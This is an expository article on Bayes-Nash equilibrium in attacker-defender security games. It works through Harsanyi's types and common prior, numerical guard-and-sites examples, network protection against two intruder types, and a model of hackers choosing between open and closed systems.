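# Bayes-Nash equilibrium when an attacker's type or available actions are private

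## Games in which one side knows something the other does not

A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies for players who are unsure about one another. Each player does as well as it can on average, given the probabilities it assigns to what the others might want, know or be able to do. The idea comes from economics, where a firm often has to set prices without knowing a rival's costs. It applies equally well to a defender who must protect something without knowing who will attack it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports that the systems that schedule patrols for Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service are based on game models of a defender and an attacker.

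In his Nobel lecture, the economist John Harsanyi described game theory roughly as the study of rational behaviour when each player must choose its moves by what it thinks the others' countermoves will be (Harsanyi, in *Games with incomplete information*). The Bayes-Nash equilibrium combines John Nash's 1950 definition of equilibrium, which assumes that players know exactly what game they are playing, with Harsanyi's 1967 method for analysing games without that assumption.

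### A guard and two sites

Suppose a defender has one guard and two sites, A and B, and an attacker will strike one of them. A player's action set consists of the actions open to it. The defender can post the guard at A or B, and the attacker can strike A or B. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A strike on the unguarded site gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender a payoff of −1, while a strike on the guarded site fails and gives both 0. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so this is a zero-sum game.

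No fixed choice is safe for the defender. If the defender always guards A, an attacker who works this out will strike B and succeed every time. The defender does better by choosing at random. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy, and a rule that picks among actions with set probabilities a mixed strategy. As examples of mixed strategies, *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) gives an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs.

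Let p be the probability that the guard is at A. A strike on A then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and a strike on B with probability p. The attacker can choose whichever site gives the higher probability, so the defender makes that probability as low as possible by setting p = 1/2, where both equal 1/2. The attacker should also strike each site half the time, because if it favoured A, the defender could post the guard there. The attacker then gains 1/2 on average and the defender loses 1/2. Neither can guarantee a better result, so 1/2 is the value of the game. The minimax theorem guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value in mixed strategies, and *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games* (2020) applies it to an attacker who hits several targets at once and a defender who can protect only some of them.

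Zero-sum games are a narrow class. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book made game theory a systematic subject, solved them thoroughly but had no comparable theory for players whose interests only partly conflict and who cannot make binding agreements. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) describes this gap, and in it Harsanyi says that two-person zero-sum games have very few real-life applications outside the military field. Even an attacker and a defender seldom have exactly opposed interests. For example, a thief who wants a painting gains nothing from the museum's distress.

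*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines equilibrium in a way that covers all these cases. A combination of strategies is an equilibrium if each player's strategy gives that player the highest expected payoff available against the others' strategies. Holt and Roth suggest thinking of it as an announcement test: if all players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider. Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. His proof assigns to each combination of strategies the set of best replies to it, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some combination is among its own best replies. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, but in other games the payoffs can differ between equilibria,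 which makes it harder to use an equilibrium as a prediction.

The guard game is no longer zero-sum if a successful strike is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, while the defender still loses 1 either way. Gan and colleagues use this example, but they let the attacker observe the defender's probabilities first. If the two sides choose at the same time instead, the guard stands at A three quarters of the time in equilibrium. The attacker then expects 3 × 1/4 from A and 1 × 3/4 from B, and so has no reason to prefer either site. The attacker strikes each site half the time, which leaves the defender with no reason to prefer either post.

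Each side's equilibrium probability, three quarters for the defender and one half for the attacker, depends only on the other side's payoffs. A defender who does not know the attacker's payoffs therefore cannot work out its own equilibrium strategy, and a wrong guess can make attacks more likely to succeed. If the defender guards A three quarters of the time but the attacker values the two sites equally, the attacker will go to B and succeed three times in four. Guarding each site equally often would have held the attacker to success half the time.

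The even split is a fallback that caps the defender's expected loss at 1/2 whatever the attacker wants. As Gan and colleagues point out, a player can compute such a cautious ("maximin") strategy with no information about its opponent. But this strategy ignores anything the defender does know. If the defender were sure that the attacker could not reach B, a guard permanently at A would stop every attack, while the even split would stop only half. Most real defenders have some idea of who might attack but are not certain.

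### Incomplete and imperfect information

Even in the first version of the guard game, neither player could see what the other had chosen. Game theorists call this imperfect information. Williams (1954), in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer for lay readers, illustrates it with poker, where players don't know each other's hole cards. They still know the deck, the ranking of the hands and what a win is worth.

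A defender who does not know what the attacker wants has incomplete information, which Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguished from imperfect information. Imperfect information means that a player does not know some earlier moves, whether made by other players or by chance. A player with incomplete information lacks knowledge of the rules of the game. It may not know the others' payoffs (or even its own), the actions open to them, or how much they know about the situation. Later teaching material often uses a narrower definition, and Ohio State University's *Bayesian Games* reserves "incomplete" for uncertainty about payoffs. The difference matters little, because Harsanyi argued that uncertainty about a player's available actions can be treated as uncertainty about its payoffs.

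The distinction between imperfect and incomplete information mattered because by 1967 theorists had written a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the second. Harsanyi considered this a major deficiency, because people in economic, political and military life often do not fully know what game they are playing.

### The regress of expectations

Harsanyi thought the theory had stalled because each side must reason about the other's beliefs, with no natural place to stop. In the guard example, suppose the defender does not know which site the attacker prefers. Where to post the guard then depends on what the defender believes about the attacker's payoffs. A sensible attacker realises this, so its choice depends on what it believes the defender believes. If it badly wants A but suspects that the defender has found this out, it may do better at B. The defender must then consider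 whether the attacker suspects it of knowing, and so on.

Harsanyi called the first of these beliefs a first-order expectation, the belief about it a second-order expectation, and so on. They quickly become unwieldy when written as probabilities. A first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the opponent's possible payoff functions. A second-order expectation is a probability distribution over the first-order distributions the opponent might hold, and each further level is a distribution over the distributions of the level below. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. Each of n players needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, so a player in a five-player game needs 4 first-order and 16 second-order expectations.

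Harsanyi credited Robert Aumann with having shown that the technical difficulties of this approach could be overcome. But he objected that any model built this way would be extremely complicated and cumbersome, and he proposed a way to avoid building one.

### Types, a common prior and a lottery

Harsanyi's method replaces a game that nobody fully understands with one whose rules everyone knows, but in which the players don't see something that happened earlier. This turns incomplete information into imperfect information, which theorists already knew how to handle.

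The construction begins by combining everything relevant to the game that a player knows privately into a single type. The attacker's type covers what each site is worth to it, what it is able to do, and what it believes about the defender. The method depends on including these beliefs, and they remain part of the standard definition. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) describes type spaces in which every type comes with a belief about the payoffs and the other players' types.

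The model also lists the types that each player might have and assigns a probability to every combination of them. This distribution is the prior. Harsanyi assumed that all the players know it, which makes it a common prior. Before play begins, a lottery draws one type for each player according to these probabilities. Game theorists call the lottery a move by "nature", a fictitious player with no interests of its own. Each player sees only its own type and then chooses an action.

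In this new game, the rules are no longer in doubt. The defender knows every possible type of attacker, how likely each is, and what each would want. It doesn't know which type was drawn, much as a poker player cannot see one of the cards.

Numbers make it plainer how this disposes of the regress. Suppose the attacker is either a specialist, who wants what is kept at A, or an opportunist, who is happy with either site. The defender has an informant who sometimes sends word that A is the target, so the defender also has two types, warned and unwarned. The informant is not very reliable and occasionally raises the alarm over an opportunist. In 100 draws of the lottery, the common prior gives these frequencies:

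| | Defender warned | Defender unwarned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker is a specialist | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Attacker is an opportunist | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Before hearing anything, the defender gives a specialist a probability of 20%. To revise that figure after a warning it uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis H on evidence E. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) recommends for reasoning from effects back to causes, the rule is:

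P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

Here H is "the attacker is a specialist" and E is "a warning came". A specialist sets off a warning with probability 0.75 (15 cases out of 20), and an opportunist with probability 0.125 (10 out of 80). Bayes' rule gives 0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.125) = 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. A defender who receives a warning therefore believes there is a 60% chance that the attacker is a specialist, while a defender who receives none puts the chance at 5 in 75, or about 7%.

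The attacker can use the same table. A specialist knows its own type and finds that the defender is warned in 15 cases out of 20. It can also compute what each type of defender will conclude, so it has a complete second-order expectation: with probability 3/4 the defender believes the attacker is 60% likely to be a specialist, and with probability 1/4 about 7% likely. For an opportunist, the same calculation gives probabilities of 1/8 and 7/8. The defender can work out both of these expectations, which gives the third order, and the regress continues indefinitely. The four numbers in the table determine every level, so nobody has to specify the levels separately.

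Harsanyi's own example, the pair of competing firms, has the same structure. He assumed four random events: two determine each firm's costs and financial resources, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. The informant in the guard game has the same role as the second pair.

In real life no lottery takes place, and the defender has only its own subjective probabilities about the attacker. Harsanyi postulated that each player's subjective probabilities about the others equal the ones it would derive from the prior after seeing its own type. He held that the original game and the lottery game are then equivalent for purposes of decision, so a player should choose the same way in both. Harsanyi's "Bayesian" player assigns probabilities to everything it does not know and maximises its expected payoff, treating a subjective probability of 60% exactly as it would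 treat known odds of 60%. If one accepts this view of rational choice, it makes no difference whether a lottery took place.

The condition that the probabilities match is more restrictive. It requires a single table of probabilities to generate every player's beliefs, and no such table exists for some sets of beliefs. Harsanyi knew this and treated those cases separately.

### A random event or a draw from a population

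There are two ways to interpret the lottery. In the first, the players are fixed and chance determines their attributes, so the same attacker could have been a specialist or an opportunist. In the second, there is a population of possible attackers, a fifth of them specialists, and the lottery picks which one plays.

Harsanyi thought the population picture, in which the first move selects the players, better represented the social process that produces such encounters. He described it as the view of a properly informed outside observer, who has all the information that the players share and none that is private to any of them. A defender considering where a prior could come from can therefore ask what such an observer could say about attackers in general. However, the picture conflicts with the formal definition of a game, which requires the players' identities to be settled before the first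 move.

Treating the attacker's type as the outcome of a random event fits the definition, but it requires the fiction that the attacker exists, however briefly, before knowing its own type. This fiction does little harm as long as each player chooses only after seeing its type. Harsanyi warned that it can mislead when the analysis has players choose a complete plan before learning their types.

Reinhard Selten, who later shared the Nobel prize with Harsanyi and Nash, suggested a version that avoids the fiction by treating every type as a separate player. Each player chooses a strategy, and the lottery then selects which ones are active. The guard game would have four players: a specialist, an opportunist, a warned defender and an unwarned defender. This adds two fictitious players, but each of the four knows its type from the start and chooses a strategy for the case in which the lottery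 selects it.

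## Bayes-Nash equilibrium and the attacker's policy for each type

Game theorists call Harsanyi's lottery game a Bayesian game. Besides its players, a finite Bayesian game consists of:

- a finite set of types for each player
- a finite action set for each player
- a common prior P, which gives the probability of every combination of types
- a payoff function for each player, which depends on everyone's actions and everyone's types

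All the players know this description, and each also knows its own type. Wolitzky (2024), in *Fundamental Solution Concepts*, starts from a looser version in which each type holds some belief about the others, and treats the common prior as an extra assumption. Every type of a player has the same action set here, but we can model an action that some type cannot take by giving that type a prohibitively low payoff for it.

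A strategy in this game has to give an instruction for every type the player might turn out to be. The attacker's strategy is its policy, a function σ that takes a type t and returns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Harsanyi called such a function a "normalized strategy" and read it as a conditional statement about what the player would do if its type were this or that. (In a game with several moves, the policy also depends on what the attacker has observed.)

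Once a player knows its own type, it can work out what each action is worth on average. This is its interim payoff. For player i with type tᵢ it is

Uᵢ(a given tᵢ) = Σ P(t₋ᵢ given tᵢ) × uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)

Here t₋ᵢ stands for the types of the other players, σ₋ᵢ for their strategies and uᵢ for player i's payoff, and the sum runs over every combination of types the others might have. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every action a in that player's action set,

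Uᵢ(σᵢ(tᵢ) given tᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(a given tᵢ)

Comparing the strategy with single actions is enough, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs. For the same reason, if a type mixes between two actions in equilibrium, both must have the same expected payoff.

A defender with no private information has only one type. In equilibrium, its choice must maximise its payoff averaged over the attacker's types, with each type acting as the policy prescribes. Every finite Bayesian game has at least one equilibrium because it can be rewritten as an ordinary finite game, to which Nash's theorem applies.

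### Two sites and two types of attacker

The guard game illustrates the definition. The sites are now called 1 and 2, because A and B will stand for attacker types. If a strike succeeds, the attacker gains the value it places on the site and the defender loses the same amount. If the attacker strikes the guarded site, both sides get 0.

| | Value of site 1 | Value of site 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
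| Type A | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Type B | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

Let p be the probability that the guard is at site 1. Type A expects 4(1 − p) from striking site 1 and p from striking site 2, so it prefers site 1 until p reaches 0.8. Type B expects 1 − p from site 1 and 2p from site 2, and it switches to site 2 much sooner, at p = 1/3. If each type picks its better site, the defender's expected loss is:

- 2.5 − 2.5p when p is below 1/3 and both types strike site 1
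- 2 − p when p is between 1/3 and 0.8, so that A strikes site 1 and B strikes site 2
- 1.5p when p is above 0.8 and both types strike site 2

The loss falls until p = 0.8 and then rises. Since the game is zero-sum, the defender's equilibrium strategy minimises this loss. The defender therefore guards site 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 1.2 on average.

At p = 0.8, B always attacks site 2, because it expects 1.6 there and only 0.2 at site 1. A expects 0.8 from either site, so its own payoffs don't determine which one it attacks. Its probabilities must also make the defender indifferent between guarding the two sites, since otherwise the defender would move the guard. If A attacks site 1 with probability a, a guard there saves the defender ½ × 4a = 2a on average. A guard at site 2 saves ½ × (1 − a) from A and ½ × 2 from B, for a total of 1.5 − 0.5a. The two are equal when a = 0.6.

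In equilibrium, the attacker's policy is therefore to attack site 1 with probability 0.6 and site 2 with probability 0.4 if its type is A, and to attack site 2 if its type is B. The interim payoffs are 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B, and their average is the defender's loss of 1.2.

### Choosing before or after learning one's type

We can model the attacker as choosing its whole policy before it learns its type, or as choosing a single action afterwards. If it chooses beforehand, it maximises its ex ante payoff, which is the average of its interim payoffs weighted by the prior. In the example, this is ½ × U(A) + ½ × U(B).

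The two approaches give the same equilibria as long as every type has positive probability. Each type's action affects only that type's term in the sum. If either type could gain by changing its action, the change would raise the sum, so the policy would not be optimal ex ante. Conversely, if neither type can gain, no change to the policy can raise the sum.

The exception is a type with probability zero, such as a type C that the model lists but the prior rules out. C's term in the sum has zero weight, so a policy could have C choose a suboptimal action and still be optimal ex ante. Wolitzky therefore calls the ex ante definition more permissive. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025) states the equivalence without this exception. In a game with a single move, the exception matters little because the defender also gives C zero weight.

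Harsanyi based his warning about plans made in advance on a bargaining game in the second part of his paper (1968), where the ex ante form is misleading. He argued that this happens because the ex ante form treats players as if they committed themselves before learning their types, whereas in a Bayesian game they do so only afterward. Before learning its type, a bargainer might accept a worse deal for one type in return for a better deal for another. Once it learns that it is the type with the worse deal, it has no reason to agree. To avoid this problem, Harsanyi kept the full policies but judged them by their interim payoffs, which he called the semi-normal form.

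### Why the policy covers types that are not there

The equilibrium has to specify what both A and B would do, even though only one of them attacks. The defender doesn't know which one it is facing, so where it puts the guard depends on what both would do. When A chooses its policy, it has to take into account how B's policy affects the guard's position.

If the defender can recognise A, it still guards site 1 with probability 0.8, but A strikes site 1 only 20% of the time, compared with 60% when its type is hidden. A's values are the same in both cases. When the type is hidden, however, B's attacks on site 2 already give the defender a strong reason to guard that site, so A must attack site 1 more often to keep the guard there. Checking whether 60% is an equilibrium choice for A therefore requires knowing B's part of the policy.

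The change for B is even larger. B never strikes site 1 when its type is hidden, but it would strike there with probability 2/3 if the defender knew its type. That defender would guard site 1 with probability 1/3.

Solving a separate game for each type therefore gives the wrong answer. *Bayesian Games* (Narahari, 2012) shows this with an example adapted from Roger Myerson. Company 1 must set a high or low price without knowing whether company 2 makes a similar product (probability 0.6) or a different one (0.4). Company 2 does best with a low price if its product is similar and a high price if it is different, whatever company 1 does. Company 1 earns 1 if the two prices match and 0 otherwise. If company 1 knew that the product was different, it would also charge a high price, and company 2 would earn 2. Because it doesn't know, it charges a low price, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.6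 instead of 0.4. A company 2 with a different product then earns 4, so, like B, it profits from being mistaken for the other type.

An ex post equilibrium is stricter and does not depend on the prior. In it, no player would want to change its strategy even after learning everyone's type. The Brown notes give a small example of a game with no ex post equilibrium, and the guard game has none either. The same value of p would have to be right against A alone and against B alone, but the right value is 0.8 against A and 1/3 against B.

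### What the defender loses by not knowing

If the defender always learned the attacker's type in time, it would lose 0.8 on average against A and 2/3 against B, or about 0.73 per attack overall. Not knowing the type raises this loss by about 0.47. The whole increase comes from B, whose expected payoff rises from 2/3 to 1.6, while A's stays at 0.8.

The defender does worse if it plans against a single attacker whose values are the average of the two types' values. Those averages are (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 for site 1 and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for site 2. The defender would then set 2.5(1 − p) = 1.5p, so it would guard site 1 with probability p = 0.625 and plan for an expected loss of about 0.94. Against this policy, A strikes site 1 and expects 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, while B strikes site 2 and expects 2 × 0.625 = 1.25. The defender's expected loss is therefore 1.375, which is higher than both the 0.94 it planned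 for and the equilibrium loss of 1.2.

The averaging would be correct if the attacker did not know its own type either. In his model, Harsanyi replaced anything unknown to all the players with its expected value. Suppose A and B were two possible sets of contents at the sites, and the attacker did not know which was there. It would then act on the averages, and the defender's 62.5% would be the equilibrium strategy.

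| Who knows the attacker's type | Probability of guarding site 1 | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.8 against A, 0.33 against B | 0.73 |
| Neither side | 0.625 | 0.94 |
| Attacker only, defender plays the equilibrium | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| Attacker only, defender plans for the average | 0.625 | 1.375 |

The damage comes from the attacker knowing more than the defender. A defender who knows nothing about the type does considerably better when the attacker knows nothing about it either.

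### Types as players, and the number of policies

The guard game can be written out as an ordinary game in which the attacker's actions are whole policies. With two sites and two types there are four pure policies. The entries are the defender's expected losses, averaged over the two types:

| Attacker's policy | Guard at site 1 | Guard at site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both attack site 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
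| A attacks site 1, B attacks site 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A attacks site 2, B attacks site 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B both attack site 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Solving this table gives the same equilibrium as before. The attacker uses the second policy with probability 0.6 and the fourth with probability 0.4, so A attacks site 1 with probability 0.6 and B always attacks site 2. The result is the same whether the attacker draws a whole policy at random before learning its type or randomises after learning it. Harsanyi could use the two methods interchangeably because the players in his games never forget what they have learned.

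The table's entries have to be ex ante payoffs, because interim payoffs would include information that some players don't have (Boutilier 2011, lecture slides).

The problem with this form is its size, because an attacker with m actions and k types has mᵏ pure policies. Two actions and two types give 4 policies, but ten of each give ten billion.

Selten's version of the game, in which each type is a separate player, is much more compact. Game theorists call it the type-agent representation. Ten types become ten agents with ten actions each, and one hundred probabilities describe everything they do. Each agent's payoff is the interim payoff of its type. The lottery activates only one of the attacker's agents, so they never meet, and a separate table of payoffs against the defender for each type is enough. (A compact description does not always make an equilibrium quick to compute, which becomes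 important when the defender commits first.)

In Selten's original version, agents not selected by the lottery receive nothing. The lottery selects A's agent half the time, so that agent expects half of A's interim payoff. Harsanyi observed that this does not change which action is best for the agent, because it multiplies all the agent's expected payoffs by the same positive number.

A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among these agents, which in the guard game are the defender, A and B. Because each type is a separate agent, it maximizes only its own payoff. A would never accept a lower payoff to benefit B, although both are versions of the same attacker.

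### Defending a network against two kinds of intruder

In computer security, a defender often has many targets, and protecting them is expensive. Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy, in *Efficient Network Protection Games Against Multiple Types of Strategic Attackers*, study a network whose nodes differ in value. The defender divides a limited resource among the nodes, pays for each unit used and may hold some back. More protection makes an attack on a node less likely to succeed but never impossible.

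The attacker can be one of two types. One wants to do as much damage as possible and so prefers valuable nodes. The other only wants to get in and treats all nodes alike. In both cases, the defender's losses depend on the value of the node. The defender also bears the cost of protection, so the game is not zero-sum.

If the defender knows which type it faces, it needs a very different defence for each. Against the damage-maximiser, it protects only the nodes above some cut-off value. Against the infiltrator, it protects either every node or none, because an infiltrator would go to any node left uncovered. In a wireless example with five channels, the defender covers all five if protection uses no more than 5% of a channel's capacity, and none if it uses more.

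Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy then made the attacker's type private in *Cost-Efficient Network Protection Games Against Uncertain Types of Cyber-Attackers*. They describe the equilibrium allocation as a "mixture" of the two separate defences. The two types largely divide the network between them, with the damage-maximiser attacking the more valuable nodes and the infiltrator the less valuable ones, and they have at most one node in common. This is because the damage-maximiser will consider a less valuable node only if it is easier to break into than the valuable ones. The infiltrator cares only about ease, so it strictly prefers the less valuable node in that case. When the defender covers the whole network, it protects the valuable nodes as it would against the damage-maximiser alone and the others as it would against the infiltrator alone, rather than using a weighted average of the two defences.

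The same pattern appears in a guard game with three sites and no costs. Suppose a damage-maximiser values the sites at 3, 2 and 1, an infiltrator values each site at 1, and the attacker is a damage-maximiser with probability 0.4. The game is again zero-sum.

| Defence | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against the damage-maximiser alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.08 |
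| Best against the infiltrator alone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Equilibrium with the type hidden | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

The third row is not a weighted average of the first two. In the equilibrium, the damage-maximiser is indifferent between sites 1 and 2, and the infiltrator is indifferent between sites 2 and 3, so site 2 is the only site in both pairs.

In the two-site game, by contrast, the equilibrium defence of 0.8 is the defence against A alone. With only two sites, the defender chooses a single number, and its expected loss changes direction only where one of the types switches sites. Those points are the defences against each type alone, 0.8 for A and 1/3 for B, so the best choice is always one of the two (apart from ties). The defender acts as if it faced only A when the prior probability of A is above 1/3, and only B when it is below. As that probability rises from 1/3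 to 1, the defence stays at 0.8, while A's probability of striking site 1 falls from 1 to 0.2.

The network game also has cases like this, and a mixture is only one of the possible outcomes. When defending against the damage-maximiser uses all the defender's resources, the defender allocates them exactly as it would against that type alone. When protection costs too much, the defender also ignores the nodes that only an infiltrator would attack, and leaves some of its resources unused. Only these two outcomes occur in the paper's numerical example, which has five nodes and a 60% chance of a damage-maximiser. The defender protects three nodes when costs are low and fewer as they rise, and it doesn't cover the whole network at any cost level.

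### Hackers who choose their targets

In these models a type is little more than a list of what each target is worth. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use a richer one. They ask whether hiding how a computer system works makes it safer, and model the hackers who might search it for flaws. A hacker's type has three parts:

- ethics: a good hacker reports a flaw so that someone can fix it, and a bad one exploits it
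- skill, which improves the chance of finding a flaw before the others do
- motivation, which determines how much finding one is worth to the hacker

A hacker's strategy gives, for each type, the probability of searching each system or none. Only searching a closed system has a cost, k. The first hacker to find a flaw "wins" the system, whose owner is not a player. Park and Park call a system more secure if a good hacker is more likely to win it and a bad one less likely.

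Park and Park's simplest model has two hackers, one open system and one closed system, and leaves out motivation. Winning is worth more to a bad hacker than to a good one, because selling or exploiting a flaw usually pays better than reporting it. So at any given skill level, a bad hacker will pay k whenever a good one would. To show that the two kinds behave differently, Park and Park rule out equilibria in which everyone searches the same system. If both hackers always chose the closed system, either could switch to the open one, win it for certain and avoid paying k. If both always chose the open system, a bad hacker with very little skill would win less than half the time. That hacker would do better searching the closed system alone, as long as winning is worth at least 2k to it. In equilibrium, some bad hackers therefore search the closed system while equally skilled good hackers search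 the open one. A hacker who wins the closed system is more likely to be bad than one who wins the open system.

That result leaves out the possibility that nobody finds anything, which is the strongest argument for secrecy. Their larger model allows for it by making the number of hackers random. The hackers' motivation varies but tends to be higher among the bad ones. A closed system is still less likely to have a winner, but with enough hackers both systems almost certainly have one, and the comparison then depends on who wins. If five hackers on average search a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. With enough hackers, a good one is more likely to win the open system than the closed one. The conclusion that a bad hacker is more likely to win the closed system requires a further assumption that very high motivation is distinctly more common among bad hackers.

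In the larger model, good and bad hackers with the same skill and motivation make the same choice about where to search. Their choices differ overall only because bad hackers tend to be more motivated. The type still includes ethics because ethics determines what happens after a hacker finds a flaw.

In this model, a defender who took its prior from the general population of hackers would underestimate the danger. If 20% of all hackers are bad, more than 20% of those who search a closed system are bad, because the cost of searching keeps out hackers with less to gain. The types a particular defender meets therefore depend partly on the attackers' equilibrium choices.

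The conclusion is sensitive to the assumption that searching an open system is free. Park and Park's proof needs this to hold for at least some good hackers, and it does not carry over directly if every hacker faces even a small search cost. They also give good and bad hackers the same distribution of skill to isolate the effect of rewards. If the most skilled hackers were mostly good or mostly bad, the result could be stronger or weaker.

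## When the attacker's available actions are private

The attackers in the two-site guard game could all strike either site and differed only in what they wanted. Real attackers also differ in what they can do. One burglar can open a safe and another can only rob the till, so a guard who doesn't know which one is coming doesn't know the attacker's action set.

### Harsanyi's reduction

Harsanyi held that players can be ignorant of the rules of a game in three basic ways. They may not know what physical outcome each combination of strategies produces, how much some player values the outcomes, or which strategies some player has. He argued that every other kind of ignorance reduces to one of these, and sometimes a modeller can describe the same situation in more than one of these ways. His example is a battle in which one side does not know how many firearms of a given quality the other side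 has. If a strategy means firing a certain percentage of the firearms, the first side knows the enemy's options but cannot predict how much destruction each would cause. If a strategy means firing a certain number, the first side can predict the destruction but doesn't know whether the enemy has that option.

Harsanyi treated uncertainty about what an opponent knows as uncertainty about which strategies the opponent has. For example, only an attacker who can tell whether the guard is late can follow the plan "strike site 1 if the guard is late, otherwise site 2". With two sites, that attacker has four possible plans, while an attacker who cannot tell has two. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker knows when the guard is late is therefore unsure which plans the attacker has.

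Harsanyi then turned uncertainty about strategies into uncertainty about payoffs. The first step is to collect every strategy that player i really has, together with every strategy that any player thinks i might have:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ⁽⁰⁾ ∪ Sᵢ⁽¹⁾ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾

Here Sᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the true set, and Sᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the largest set that player j thinks possible. We then assume that all players know the combined list and that every strategy on it is physically possible. Any type that lacks a strategy receives an extremely low payoff for using it, whatever the other players do. For example, an attacker who cannot reach site 1 is modeled as one who can go there but always receives an extremely low payoff for doing so.

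The defender's probabilities stay the same. If it thought there was a 30% chance that the attacker could not reach site 1, it now thinks there is a 30% chance that the attacker's payoff from site 1 is prohibitively low. Harsanyi concluded that treating the list of actions as known loses no generality, and he defined a game with incomplete information as one in which everyone knows the strategies but not the payoffs. The list must still include every action that matters, because a defender cannot assign a probability to the payoff of an action it has never conceived of.

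### Action sets that depend on the type

The more direct method is to let the type determine the action set. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) gives each type t its own subset A(t) of the player's actions, and an attacker of type t must choose from A(t). The condition for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the same as before, except that an attacker of type t can deviate only to other actions in A(t). In Selten's version of the game, where each type is a separate player, this gives some players shorter lists of actions. Nash's theorem allows that, so every finite game of this kind still has an equilibrium. *Existence of Equilibrium in Bayesian Games with Infinitely Many Players* also lets action sets depend on the state of nature, in a much more general setting.

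The direct method and Harsanyi's reduction give the same equilibria if the penalty is large enough to make each missing action strictly worse than some available action, whatever the other players do. No type then uses a missing action in equilibrium, because it could gain by switching to an available one. Comparisons between available actions are the same in both versions, so an equilibrium of the penalised version is also an equilibrium of the direct version. Conversely, an equilibrium of the direct version survives when the modeller adds the penalised actions, because no type would want to switch to them. The defender's payoff from a missing action doesn't affect the equilibria, since no attacker takes that action.

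Some problems fit the direct method. *Generalized Bayesian Nash Equilibrium with Continuous Type and Action Spaces* (2024) cites a contest in which each player's private budget limits its spending, and a pricing game in which a firm's costs determine the range of prices it can charge. In a traffic model, a driver's type can be the start and end of the journey, which determine the available routes. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) extends one of its theorems to two-player games in which both actions and payoffs depend on the state of the world.

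The reduction also works in reverse. *The power of mediators* (2025) converts an ordinary Bayesian game into one with type-dependent action sets by giving each type its own copy of every action. "Strike site 1 as type A" and "strike site 1 as type B" become different actions, each available only to the type it names. A player's type then affects payoffs only through the copy the player uses. Whether a model puts private information into payoffs or into action sets is therefore partly a matter of convenience.

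One method can still be more convenient than the other. *The power of mediators*, which studies how much social welfare is lost when players act in their own interest, assumes that payoffs are never negative, and a heavily negative penalty would violate this. With the direct method, theorems proved for fixed action sets do not automatically carry over, so *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* has to adapt both its definition of equilibrium and the condition behind its welfare bounds.

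Harsanyi's reduction also requires that an action's availability not depend on what the other players do. *Generalized Bayesian Nash Equilibrium with Continuous Type and Action Spaces* allows a player's options to depend on its rivals' choices as well as on its own type, a case the paper describes as much more complex. A low payoff that applies only when a rival makes a certain choice doesn't rule out an action in advance, because a player might take it hoping the rival will choose something else.

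Both methods also assume that the attacker knows what it can do. An attacker who is unsure whether it can reach site 1 can still try, so the model should treat the attempt as an available action with an uncertain result, using the payoffs of success and failure without any penalty.

### An attacker who may reach only one site

Suppose every attacker values site 1 at 4 and site 2 at 1, like type A in the earlier two-site example, but with probability r the attacker is restricted and can reach only site 2. The attacker knows whether it is restricted, while the defender knows only r. Payoffs from a strike follow the same rules as in that example.

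Let p be the probability that the guard is at site 1. A restricted attacker always strikes site 2 and expects p. An unrestricted attacker has type A's payoffs, so it prefers site 1 until p reaches 0.8. The defender's expected loss is:

- 4(1 − r)(1 − p) + rp when p is at most 0.8
- p when p is above 0.8 and both types strike site 2

The first expression equals 4(1 − r) − (4 − 5r)p, which falls as p rises if r is below 0.8. The second always rises with p. So for any r below 0.8, the defender does best at p = 0.8, where its loss is 0.8. Both values are the same as in a game where every attacker can reach both sites.

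The unrestricted attacker's behaviour does change. Suppose it strikes site 1 with probability a. On average, a guard saves 4(1 − r)a at site 1 and 1 − (1 − r)a at site 2. The defender is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives a = 1/(5(1 − r)). An unrestricted attacker therefore strikes site 1 more often when such attackers are rarer, and the total probability of a strike on site 1, (1 − r)a, stays at 1/5.

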